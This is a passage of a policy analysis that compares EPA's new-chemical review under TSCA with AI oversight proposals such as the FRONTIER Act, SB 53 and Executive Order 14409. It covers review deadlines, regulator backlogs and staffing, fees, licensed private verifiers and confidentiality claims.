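1. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing.
2. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by day 40 at the latest. At the hearing, the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses on day 45, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order before then.
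4. The final order lasts 90 days. If it began on day 45, it ends on day 135 unless the secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the government missed one of these dates, the developer could generally resume. The secretary could issue another provisional order only if the facts had changed materially. Clearance is therefore the default, but the government has a strong power to interrupt it. Breaking an order while it is in force could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

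The orders would be hard to evade by making a new version of the model. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified copies and any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, as in distillation.

The bill would also take some power away from the government by making these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could then challenge a step like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models in court if the government had justified it by such a risk.

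### Who pays for delay and who needs evidence

The table compares the rules on the points that matter most when time runs out.

| Rule | If the government is late | Evidence needed to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA before 2016 | The company may start | Too little information, plus possible risk or large exposure |
| TSCA since 2016 | The company must wait | Too little information is enough |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer may release | CAISI has no power to restrict |
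| Executive Order 14409 | The developer may release | The order gives no power to restrict |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer may proceed, or resume when an order lapses | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view and then a written finding |

Under OpenAI's blueprint and the executive order, the public bears the risk if the government is slow. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public bears that risk until the secretary acts. The developer then faces a delay of up to 45 days over a suspicion that may turn out to be mistaken. A 45-day delay matters more to an AI company than to most chemical companies, because a competitor may release a better model in that time.

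The FRONTIER Act could also recreate the problem EPA had before 2016. Missing information is not a ground for an emergency order, so the secretary would need evidence of a grave and imminent danger, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. If the developer had not done much testing, the secretary would have little evidence to justify an order.

The bill offers a partial remedy. At any time, the new under secretary could require a "very large" developer to obtain an extra outside assessment, for example to check an earlier result or after a significant change in risk. Any outside assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months count as very large. The under secretary could not require the extra assessment from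 a smaller company with a dangerous model, and the secretary might first learn of the danger from an incident report.

A rule modeled on EPA's current powers would let the regulator act because information is missing. If a developer had not run the required tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons, the regulator could restrict the model until the developer ran them, without first showing that the model was dangerous. That would remove the incentive to skip tests. It would also let a cautious or hostile regulator hold up almost any model, because nobody can test for every possible ability. Congress could reduce that risk by tying the power to a published list of tests and setting a time limit on each restriction.

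### Training and internal use

The main AI proposals differ most from the chemical rule on use inside the company, for which Pellworth would also have to wait.

OpenAI's proposed mandatory evaluation would apply only to public release. The blueprint also calls for outside organizations to regularly assess highly capable models in internal use and how far AI is speeding up AI development. CAISI would receive the results, so it could learn about a model before release, but it could not limit the company's use of that model. The executive order lets developers ask about a model still under development, which again depends on the developer choosing to ask.

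The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover development, deployment and internal use, so the secretary could stop a training run or forbid a company to use a model in its own research. But the bill does not require notice of a training run, so the secretary might not know that one was under way. The power would be more useful alongside the staged notices described earlier. If a company had to report a surprising test result halfway through training, the secretary would learn of the run and have some evidence for an order.

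Requiring an affirmative determination before every training run would be expensive because the developer's chips would sit idle during the wait. The regulator would also have only forecasts to judge. A mandatory wait is easier to justify once there is a model to test, before the developer uses it widely or gives it to others.

### When waiting is worth the cost

The best default also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off access after a late finding of danger, although it can't undo harm already done or recover stolen weights. Once it has published the weights, a late finding is almost useless. EPA had a milder version of this problem with chemicals that had got past the first review. Requiring an affirmative determination is therefore easier to justify for published weights than for a model that stays on the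 company's servers.

For models on company servers, the semiconductor orders suggest a compromise. If the regulator had not finished its review by the deadline, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers for perhaps 60 days, with close monitoring and certain functions turned off. The limits would end when the regulator cleared the model and would tighten if the developer failed to deliver the missing tests. The developer would earn some revenue in the meantime, and the regulator would gain time without a complete ban. The weakness, as the lawsuit over the chip chemicals shows, is that the regulator has to choose the limits before it knows how dangerous the product is.

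## Regulator capacity and late reviews

The choice of default matters mainly because EPA rarely finishes its reviews on time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for new and existing chemicals since 2016. EPA completed 1,163 reviews of premanufacture notices from 2017 to 2022, and it typically made its finding within 90 days less than 10 percent of the time. According to National Law Review, GAO found that between 53 and 90 percent of reviews took 181 days or longer, a range that probably reflects differences from year to year.

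Legally, EPA missed the deadline much less often than this. A company can agree to suspend the 90-day clock, and EPA officials told GAO that companies had done so in almost all the cases that ran past 90 days. Pellworth could refuse, but EPA might then issue a strict order based on an unfinished assessment. A suspension presumably also means that EPA doesn't have to refund the fee, so the legal penalty for lateness has little force.

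### Thirteen steps for one chemical

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) divides a review into 13 steps. When Pellworth's notice arrives, EPA confirms receipt and checks that the notice is complete. Chemists then make sure the hardener is not already on the Inventory and work out what later reviewers will need to know.

Three groups of specialists work partly in parallel. One estimates where the hardener will go after its release and whether it will build up there. The second assesses harm to fish and other aquatic life, and the third assesses harm to people. The three groups discuss their findings at a hazard meeting. Engineers estimate how much of the hardener the factory will release and how much workers will be exposed to. Exposure specialists estimate the exposure of consumers and the general public.

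Assessors can calculate the risk only when the exposure report is complete. A case manager then discusses the result with Pellworth, develops possible restrictions and presents them to managers at an "options meeting". Finally, EPA either clears the hardener or issues an order.

A staff shortage in any one specialty can hold up every review. EPA acknowledged in 2023 that, until recently, its new chemicals program had only two or three human health assessors. Low-volume exemption requests go through the same general assessment steps in less time, so they add to the workload of the same few assessors. Hiring more engineers would have done little to shorten the wait for a health assessment.

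### How many notices are waiting

The table uses EPA's counts of premanufacture notices, significant new use notices and notices for microorganisms. Completed reviews include notices that companies withdrew. The last column is calculated from the others, starting with 458 notices pending at the end of fiscal year 2016.

| Fiscal year | Received | Completed | Cleared without restrictions | Pending at year's end |
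|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 423 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 | 574 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 374 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 | 249 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 302 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 | 384 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 439 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 415 |

The backlog fell by more than half between 2018 and 2020, then rose again even though companies were filing far fewer notices.

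The latest figures show little change. The American Chemistry Council counted 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026, of which 416 were past the 90-day limit and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond gives a total of 571 on June 1, down from 584 in January. That count is higher, apparently because it includes exemption requests.

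Of the 427 notices pending on August 1, 2025, EPA was waiting for companies to provide more information on 61 and to sign orders for another 72. The remaining 294, about two-thirds, were with EPA.

The 18 notices that EPA both received and decided in fiscal year 2025 took less than six months on average, compared with several years for reviews in general. Bergeson & Campbell saw this as a promising sign, but the average was bound to be low because it included only notices decided within 12 months. EPA received 154 premanufacture notices that year and completed 135.

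To learn how the delays had affected companies, GAO drew a random sample from 519 notices filed between October 2021 and April 2024 and interviewed 19 of the manufacturers. Sixteen reported delays. Eleven said that EPA's review process had harmed their relations with customers, ten that it had hurt them financially, and six that it had given existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO cautioned that the group was too small to represent all manufacturers, and it did not verify some claims, including those of financial harm.

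One company spent six weeks fixing errors in EPA's electronic filing system before the agency accepted its notice as complete. Official review times exclude such delays because the 90-day review period doesn't begin until EPA accepts the notice.

### Why reviews run late

EPA attributes its late reviews mainly to a lack of money and staff. The agency told Congress that funding for its TSCA program had stayed flat for six years, at essentially its level before the 2016 amendments, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Provides Report to Congress on Its Capacity to Implement Certain Provisions*.

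The best evidence for this explanation is a March 2022 staffing analysis reported in *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General. The branch that assesses risk had the equivalent of 26 full-time staff, and casework alone would occupy all of them. Writing guidance, improving computer systems, training and other work would take another 16 staff.

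EPA also says that the 2016 amendments increased its workload about fivefold, because it used to issue risk findings on about 20 percent of submissions and now has to issue one on each. This is less convincing, since Bergeson & Campbell object that EPA also reviewed the other 80 percent, without writing a formal finding. Companies also file fewer full notices, 167 in 2024 compared with 589 in fiscal year 2015. Findings on 20 percent of the 2015 notices would number about 118, so issuing one on every 2024 notice is an increase of roughly 40 percent. The work has grown by more than that, because each finding now has to cover more possible uses of the chemical, but probably not fivefold.

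More staff seemed to help. For fiscal year 2023, President Biden requested another $59.2 million and 175 positions for the TSCA program. Congress provided $19.7 million, enough for 65 positions, 11 of them in the New Chemicals Division. With new hires and staff on loan, the number of human health assessors rose to almost a dozen. Completed reviews rose from 145 in 2023 to 216 in 2024, although the pace slowed again in 2025.

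Weak management has made the shortage worse. The inspector general's auditors examined 52 of the division's guidance documents and found that 36 had gone more than a year without a review and 48 lacked a final signature. EPA had no guidance on how to assess exposure until staff wrote some in 2020. The auditors also received 19 emails in nine months announcing that record systems were down, 16 of them during working hours. GAO later found that the division did not follow seven of 13 standard practices for running a federal program. The division's draft strategic plan set five goals but did not consistently identify the resources needed to reach them.

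The inspector general blamed these failings largely on the staff shortage, so funding problems and management problems are hard to separate. If every assessor is working on cases, nobody is writing the guidance that would speed up later ones. Bergeson & Campbell agree that the program needs more money but doubt that this would be enough. They point out that EPA's hiring, contracting and computing offices also need support, and that reviewers could save time by relying on what EPA has already learned about similar chemicals.

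EPA accepted the inspector general's four recommendations and promised to act on them by January 2024. Corrective actions were still pending as of November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*.

Companies cause some of the delay, more by sending new information during a review than by filing incomplete notices. From October 2024 to July 2025, 103 of the 457 assessments EPA completed were "rework", meaning extra analysis after the first assessment in response to new information or questions. EPA had recorded 157 invalid or incomplete notices since June 2016, compared with 2,321 completed reviews.

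Rework is sometimes useful. If EPA has assumed a pessimistic value for how much of the hardener escapes into water, and Pellworth then measures the real one, the second assessment will be better than the first. But having the measurement at the start would take less work. Twelve of the 19 manufacturers wanted EPA to state more clearly what it needed, while 14 had not requested the optional meeting where they could have found out.

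### Pressure to find less risk

EPA completed 402 reviews in 2019 but only 145 in 2023. Flat funding and weak management do not explain the drop, because the program had no large funding increase before 2023 and its guidance was poor throughout. In 2019 and 2020, EPA cleared about 62 percent of the chemicals in its completed reviews without restrictions, compared with 14 percent in 2023. Clearing a chemical takes less work than negotiating an order, and EPA's policies probably also became stricter after the change of administration in 2021.

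Some EPA scientists said the faster reviews were less honest. In complaints to the inspector general's hotline in the summer of 2021, they alleged that managers used the 90-day deadline to make assessors accept unjustified changes to their work. They also said managers rewarded people for finishing quickly and finding no risk. *EPA Scientists Said They Were Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals* (Lerner, 2024) reported that managers had encouraged scientists to delete evidence of harms such as cancer and miscarriage. The scientists said managers sometimes deleted it themselves.

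The inspector general's 2023 audit left open whether this was true. It found no explicit 90-day target in the division's written performance standards and no evidence that EPA rewarded quick findings of no risk. But the auditors did not examine the disputed assessments. Until September 2021, EPA's systems did not track edits to assessment records, so it would have been hard to show who had removed a warning.

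A year later the inspector general found that three of five employees whose complaints it investigated had suffered retaliation for expressing different opinions about chemical risks, according to E&E News' *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews*. The retaliation violated EPA's scientific integrity policy and, in one case, also the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. Managers had described the scientists as "too 'conservative'". Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds* lists lower performance ratings, missed promotions and transfers among the consequences.

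In one of the cases, the inspector general found that an employee's reassignment was retaliation but that the decision not to select the employee for a temporary post was not (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2024). The investigations show that some reviewers faced retaliation for disagreeing, but because they were investigations of reprisals, they do not show which side was right about a particular chemical. In staff surveys, the share who felt able to report a suspected violation without fear of reprisal rose from 33 percent in 2020 to 63 percent in 2023.

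### What a deadline can't fix

Suppose a regulator receives 500 notices a year and has the staff to review 400. The backlog grows by 100 a year. After five years 500 notices are waiting, and if the regulator takes them in order, a new one waits

500 ÷ 400 = 1.25 years

before a reviewer picks it up. If lawmakers cut the deadline from 90 days to 60, the wait would still be 15 months. Under default clearance, the tighter deadline would let some chemicals onto the market sooner without a finished review. Under a rule requiring an affirmative determination, it would only make the same reviews later on paper.

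The regulator can only shorten the wait by increasing its capacity or reviewing in less depth. For example, if it has 40 reviewers and each review takes a tenth of one person's year, it can complete 400 reviews a year.

- **More staff.** Ten more reviewers raise capacity to 500 a year. The backlog stops growing, but 500 notices are still waiting. Clearing them within two years would take 75 reviewers.
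- **Lighter reviews for some.** The regulator gives 200 low-risk notices half the usual time and the other 300 the full amount. That takes 10 + 30 = 40 person-years, so the existing staff can keep up. The cost is any hazard that a quick review misses.
- **Less rework.** If a quarter of the reviews need half as much work again, capacity drops from 400 to about 355, and the backlog grows by 145 a year instead of 100. Better notices at the start would recover that time.

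A regulator under pressure could also review the newest notices first. It could then report meeting the deadline for 80 percent of the year's notices while older ones remained unreviewed. A useful performance report would therefore give the age of pending notices as well as the share reviewed on time.

EPA's actual situation is worse than the example. In the first ten months of fiscal year 2025, it completed notices at a rate of about 150 a year. About 450 are pending, so clearing them at that rate would take about three years, even if no new notices arrived.

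EPA tried a form of triage in 2025. EPA (2025) announced that it had completed risk assessments for 106 low-volume exemptions in two months, which were April and May according to its statistics. In those months it completed only 18 assessments of full notices, or nine a month, down from about 16 a month over the previous half year. EPA did not say whether it had moved staff from one queue to the other, but the additional exemption assessments seem to have come partly at the expense of full notices.

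### The offices that receive AI reports

AI regulators are starting with fewer filings than EPA, and most have little experience reviewing them. CAISI is the main US body for technical testing of AI models. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. EPA had $82.8 million for its chemical review programs in 2023 and still described funding as a problem. CAISI has since signed testing agreements with five leading developers, and several bills in Congress would give it or a new office much more work.

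In 2025, the European Commission reported that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. They handle the whole AI Act and promote the use of AI in Europe, so only some of them assess the most capable models. The Office can also draw on a panel of independent scientists. Its legal position is stronger than CAISI's because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, while CAISI depends on voluntary agreements.

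California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and already enforces cybersecurity rules on them. Neither state's law requires these officials to test a model. They need enough skill to recognize an alarming report and know whom to call, which is a much smaller job than EPA's job of reviewing new chemicals. But each office also needs someone who can judge whether the reasoning in a quarterly risk summary is sound, or the summary will be of little use.

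Computing access matters almost as much as staff. A toxicologist can read a rat study on an ordinary computer, but a tester checking a developer's result has to run the model, sometimes thousands of times. If the government uses the developer's machines, it saves money and avoids holding a copy of the weights that a thief could steal. But the developer can then see what the testers are trying, and could in principle change the model or its safeguards during the test. A regulator with its own secure computers would be more independent, but they would cost considerably more.

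The number of reviews should be manageable. Suppose ten developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs six specialists for four weeks:

10 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 960 person-weeks.

If reviews were spread evenly over the year, the regulator would need 20 specialists, each working 48 weeks. But releases often come close together, because companies race to match each other. If five of the models arrived in the same month, the regulator would need 30 specialists at once. It would have to either keep spare staff for busy months or accept delays when competition was fiercest.

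Late reviews also lose their value faster for AI models than for chemicals. If EPA finishes its review of the hardener two years late, the finding still describes the product Pellworth wants to sell. If CAISI takes six months to review a model that its developer replaces after four, the finding describes a product that most customers have stopped using. Some of the work, such as the tests, will carry over to the next model, but the results may not. Even an AI regulator with a short queue could therefore always be issuing findings that are out of date.

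The order of reviews therefore matters. The regulator could drop a review when a newer model replaces the old one, unless the developer has published the old model's weights, since people may then use it for years. It could also review only what has changed since the earlier model, which would go further than the EU Code's waiver for models as safe as earlier ones. The developer usually supplies the evidence that a model is similar, so the regulator would have to check some of those claims itself.

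### Paying for reviews

The 2016 amendments to TSCA let EPA collect fees from companies each year to cover up to 25 percent of the cost of carrying out the main parts of the law, or $25 million if that is less. EPA expected about $20 million in each of fiscal years 2019 and 2020 but collected $2.7 million and $5.5 million. Receipts rose to $28.6 million in 2021 and fell to $5 million in 2022. The inspector general blamed the early shortfall mainly on EPA's overestimate of how many filings and other actions would trigger a fee.

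Charging a fee for each filing also affects how many companies file. The number of notices halved in fiscal year 2019, when EPA began collecting fees under the amended law. Some companies may have filed early to avoid the fee, and others may have given up on chemicals with small markets.

Late work can also cost the agency money. Manufacturers of an existing chemical under review owe the first half of a $4.3 million fee within 180 days after EPA publishes the final plan for that review. Beveridge & Diamond noted that by June 2026 EPA had still not published the overdue plans for five chemicals. At that time, EPA's power to charge fees was set to expire before those payments could come due. It has since been extended, but only to December 11.

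EPA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut a further 61 full-time-equivalent staff from its TSCA work, nearly as many as the 65 that Congress funded in 2023. An agency that gets money in bursts has trouble using it well. EPA says recruiting someone takes at least three to six months, and the new employee then needs training from the same experienced staff who are handling cases.

An annual charge on every large AI developer would bring in steadier income than a fee for each report, and it would not give developers a reason to report less. If a regulator needed $50 million a year and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $5 million, or 0.5 percent of annual AI spending for a company that spends $1 billion. Congress should avoid giving the charge a short expiry date, because each renewal gives the companies that pay it a chance to bargain for weaker rules. It should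 also be ready to cover the shortfall when a large developer merges or leaves the market, which could cut the regulator's budget by a tenth.

More funding would not fully solve the hiring problem, because frontier developers want to employ the same people who can test a frontier model, usually at far higher pay. CAISI would need special salary rules, temporary exchanges with universities, or outside help.

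### Licensed private verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bring in outside help by requiring the very largest developers to retain licensed organizations. These organizations could pay market salaries and add staff as the industry grew. They might also catch problems during training that a government office would learn about only from a later report.

The main danger is that the verifier depends on the developer for its income. The bill's requirement would probably cover only a handful of companies, and a verifier with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its revenue if one left. It could try to keep that client without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tests or accepting the developer's explanation for a strange result. A paid verifier would still be more independent than the companies that justify their own hazard predictions under REACH, but less independent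 than an official.

Several changes could make verifiers less dependent on the developers they assess. The government could assign a verifier to each developer, collect the fees itself and pay the verifier from a common fund. It could limit each assignment to a few years, although a new team would need time to learn the developer's systems. It could also forbid verifiers from selling other services to the companies they assess. But few organizations are qualified, and many experts have worked for a frontier developer or hope to, so a strict rule on conflicts of interest might leave nobody to do the work.

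Public employment doesn't guarantee independence either. The EPA scientists who faced retaliation were federal employees with legal protection, but managers with deadlines to meet still pressured them. Verifiers and government testers would both need a permanent record of every draft, which EPA lacked before September 2021, and a way to report disagreements outside their chain of command.

A government office that licensed private verifiers would also have to check the quality of their work. It could repeat a sample of their tests, chosen without warning. In the example of 40 models a year, repeating one full assessment in five would take 192 person-weeks, or about four specialists. The office would need the same kinds of skills and computing access as a regulator that did all the testing, but less of each. If it had neither, it would be relying on the verifiers much as EPA relies on Pellworth.

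## Confidentiality claims and public access

Pellworth has to give EPA the exact structure of its hardener even if that structure is its most valuable secret. A *confidentiality claim* limits only what EPA may pass on to others. EPA's specialists work from the complete file, while workers, the factory's neighbors, independent scientists and rival companies get a copy with the confidential information removed.

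The public copy omits the hardener's structure. An outside toxicologist who knew it could repeat EPA's comparison with similar molecules and might catch a mistake.

### How a company makes a claim

Most fields on EPA's electronic form have a checkbox for marking the answer as confidential business information (CBI). If Pellworth attaches a document that contains CBI, such as a laboratory report, it must also supply a copy with the CBI removed. It must certify that it has good reason to expect disclosure to substantially harm its competitive position, and reason to believe that rivals could not easily get the information by analyzing the finished product.

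If Pellworth keeps the structure confidential, it must give the public a generic name. EPA's main rule on these claims, *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), requires the name to describe the structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the secret part. If the hardener were N-butyl-1,3-cyclohexanedimethanamine, for example, its generic name might be "N-alkyl cycloalkanedimethanamine". A chemist could tell from that name that the hardener is an amine, a family that includes many skin irritants. But the name leaves out the length of the side chain, which affects how easily the chemical passes through skin.

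TSCA does not protect health and safety studies from disclosure, except for details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* defines these studies broadly, including research on workplace exposure. For a chemical already on the market, EPA generally treats the chemical's identity as part of the study, because a report of liver damage is of little use to readers who don't know which chemical caused it.

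Companies can claim some information as confidential without giving a reason. This covers specific details of manufacturing processes, sales, production volumes, customers and suppliers. It also covers the identity of a chemical that is not yet on the market, so Pellworth can claim the hardener's structure as confidential in its premanufacture notice without explaining why.

### How claims grew

The most detailed early study of these claims is *Influence of CBI Requirements on TSCA Implementation* (1992), which the consultancy Hampshire Research Associates wrote for EPA with access to the agency's internal records for 1979 to 1990. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarized the findings for the Environmental Defense Fund, where Denison was a senior scientist. The Fund campaigns for more disclosure, but the figures come from the study that EPA paid for.

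Companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70 percent of premanufacture notices in 1979–1982, and in 92 percent by 1990. Confidentiality claims also became more common in substantial risk notices, rising from between 15 and 18 percent of notices in 1983–1985 to 48 percent in 1990. In four-fifths of the substantial risk notices with claims over the whole period, the companies withheld the chemical's name.

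Hampshire's explanation was that claims placed almost no burden on companies and EPA rarely challenged them. Until 1982, EPA required companies to justify claims for new chemicals when they filed. It then dropped the requirement, and the number of claims jumped. The timing fits the explanation well, though companies were also learning from experience how little EPA checked.

Challenging a claim took far more work than making one. EPA had to ask the company for a justification, review it, and ask the company to agree to disclosure. If the company refused, staff had to persuade EPA's lawyers to issue a formal denial and then wait 30 days in case the company went to court. Companies faced no criminal penalties for making false claims, although EPA employees could face them for wrongly disclosing a secret. In 2005 an EPA official told GAO that the agency reviewed only about 14 claims a year.

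In 1990 EPA ran a pilot program in which it challenged every confidentiality claim in a batch of health and safety submissions. Every company withdrew or narrowed its claims. One had hidden its name and the chemical's because a study had found a "highly unusual" health effect. It wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern", which is a worry about publicity rather than competition. But the pilot covered the kind of information that TSCA most clearly excludes from protection, so it doesn't show that confidentiality claims for a new chemical's structure were equally weak.

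Hampshire also compared TSCA with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial pollution. In 1988 companies filed more than 70,000 forms for the register and made only 23 trade secret claims. The register's rules required companies to justify each claim at filing, have a senior official certify it, and face penalties if it was false. The rules also limited which fields a company could hide and made each omission visible. They probably explain much of the difference, but not all of it, because the register covers known pollutants, which companies have less reason to hide than a molecule they have just invented.

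### The case for hiding a structure

Finding the right molecule is often the expensive part of developing a new chemical. Pellworth's chemists may have made hundreds of compounds that cured too slowly or turned yellow, and a rival who reads the structure of the one that worked can skip all of them. The rival also avoids the cost of a premanufacture notice. A patent would give Pellworth some protection, but Pellworth would have to publish the structure to get it, and it would eventually expire.

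*No justification* (Schwarz and Denison, 2018) quotes companies that made versions of this argument to EPA. They wrote that a competitor might replicate their product or gain "useful insight into the direction of our research activities". The argument is strongest for a molecule that is hard to identify in the finished product. If a rival could buy a can of Pellworth's paint and find the structure with ordinary laboratory equipment, secrecy would mostly hide the structure from people who lack that equipment.

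Protecting trade secrets does not explain much of what companies hid. Schwarz and Denison, both then at the Environmental Defense Fund, picked ten notices at random from those that came without a justification. In seven, the company hid its name from the public. Seven of the ten notices gave the number of exposed workers, and companies hid that number in four of them. A company's name might hint at its research plans, but the number of workers handling a chemical would hardly help anyone copy it.

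### The reforms of 2010, 2016 and 2023

EPA tightened its policy on confidentiality claims before Congress changed the law. In 2010 the agency announced that, with limited exceptions, it would deny claims that hid a chemical's identity in a health and safety study. According to EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*, it also began reviewing an estimated 16,000 or more hidden chemical identities and challenged industry to make fewer claims.

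The 2016 amendments then put several new duties into the statute.

| Requirement | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justification at filing | The company gives specific reasons for each claim | Some kinds of information need no justification |
| Expiry after ten years | EPA warns the company at least 60 days ahead, and the company can renew with new reasons | Information that needs no justification can stay secret for longer |
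| Review of identity claims | EPA decides each one within 90 days | Only for chemicals that a company has offered for sale |
| Review of other claims | EPA checks every fourth submission that contains one, to meet a legal minimum of 25 percent | The other three get no routine review |
| Unique identifiers | EPA gives a chemical with a hidden name a number and puts it on related documents | Readers can connect the documents but still don't know the chemical |
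| Wider access | States and health professionals, among others, can obtain confidential data | They generally have to agree to keep it confidential |

The earliest claims under these rules reached the ten-year limit only in June 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how many companies will renew them.

EPA's 2023 rule brought together most of the procedures for confidentiality claims. It requires electronic filing for nearly all submissions with claims, including substantial risk notices, and gives companies a short period to correct defective claims. Some commenters wanted EPA to publish the information immediately if a claim was defective, but EPA answered that this would invite long lawsuits.

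The rule leaves a gap. Until the hardener is on the market, Pellworth doesn't have to justify keeping the structure confidential. When it files its notice of commencement, it must justify any new confidentiality claim, and EPA must review that claim. But EPA concluded that the law doesn't require it to go back and review the original claim in the premanufacture notice.

Pellworth could also lose the secret through someone else's filing. If another company reports making the hardener and doesn't claim its identity as confidential, EPA may move the hardener to the public part of the Inventory. Companies objected that a customer who didn't know the exact structure could reveal the secret by accident. EPA said it would address that in individual reporting rules.

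### What EPA's reviews found

The new requirements had little visible effect at first. In 2018 Schwarz and Denison examined the public files for 69 new chemicals and found that only 19 included a document justifying the confidentiality claims. In one file, the company had redacted its reason for withholding information. The files contained 78 health and safety studies, and companies had redacted all or part of 55 of them.

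EPA published its first decisions on confidentiality claims in December 2019, three and a half years after Congress required them. In *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, Denison counted 667 decisions, of which 97.8 percent approved the claims in whole or in part. He found 23 substantial risk notices in which EPA had let companies hide the chemical's identity. In at least 13 of them, the chemical was already on the market, and he argued that these approvals broke the law. One premanufacture notice included an eight-page safety data sheet, which gives workers instructions for handling a chemical, but the public version of the sheet was a single blank page.

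EPA has since rejected many more confidentiality claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases the agency received between June 2016 and April 1, 2025.

| Final decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every claim reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied every claim reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| Total | 10,693 | 100% |

EPA may have become stricter, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because in 2021 EPA changed how it counts cases, and it has been working through older claims. The denial rate is still high given that companies had to certify their claims. In more than a quarter of the decided cases, EPA denied every claim it reviewed.

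EPA's totals imply that 7,520 of the 25,027 cases it received, or 30 percent, are still waiting for a decision, though its page lists 17,364 cases under review, which doesn't fit those totals. The agency closed another 6,814 cases without needing a decision, for example because the company withdrew its claim or the information was exempt from review. It also extended its deadline for reviewing older identity claims on the Inventory from February 2024 to February 2026.

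### Redaction in AI laws and bills

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact in its public safety framework and transparency reports. It may redact to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the redacted text for five years but does not have to send it to the state. California officials therefore start with the same redacted documents as the public, whereas EPA starts with the complete file.

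The incident reports and internal-risk summaries that developers send to the state are exempt from its public-records law.

The July House text of the FRONTIER Act would correct the weakness in SB 53's redaction rule by requiring developers to send an unredacted copy to the new under secretary of commerce. It would allow redaction on similar grounds, and also to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". An unjustified redaction could presumably bring the bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day. However, the redaction clause requires no routine check of redactions and sets no date for them to lapse.

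The bill is less clear about the annual audits of large developers. One clause would have the developer send the under secretary a redacted audit report, but the general clause on redactions seems to require the full report. If a developer relied on the narrower clause, the government might not see the auditor's most serious criticisms.

Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential. Starting in 2028, the under secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymized totals, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the individual reports.

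The House of Representatives text of the AI Incident Reporting Act would go much further, exempting everything a developer submits from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and from state and local public-records laws. Developers would not have to claim secrecy, so officials would have no claims to review. The commerce secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report that presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill does not provide for a public summary, and it limits the government's use of the reports in enforcement.

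| | TSCA | SB 53, published reports | FRONTIER Act, published reports | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government get the full version? | Yes | Not automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company give reasons? | For most claims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the government have to review the secrecy? | Identity claims and a sample of others | No | No | No |
| When does the secrecy end? | After ten years for most claims | No date | No date | No date |

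A blanket exemption from public disclosure has advantages. A developer with seven days to report a dangerous capability doesn't have to use that time arguing over redactions, and it may write more frankly if journalists can't obtain the report. The exemption also guards against a careless release that could reveal how to attack a power grid.

But the exemption would also cover harmless facts, so the public could not use these laws to learn how many reports the government had received or which companies had sent them. TSCA is more open about the equivalent document, because a company that sends EPA a substantial risk notice must also supply a public copy. The FRONTIER Act's yearly totals would be a modest improvement, but they would go to Congress and the president and would not name developers.

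### The unpublished federal testing framework

The framework required by Executive Order 14409 raises a different problem because the government is keeping its own rules secret. EPA withholds Pellworth's data, but anyone can read the rules Pellworth has to follow.

The White House completed the framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework should set the terms on which developers share models with the government, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protection. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that several large technology companies came to Washington on August 4 to review it. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under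 wraps* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. On the group's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the disclosure "very partly" revealed the policy.

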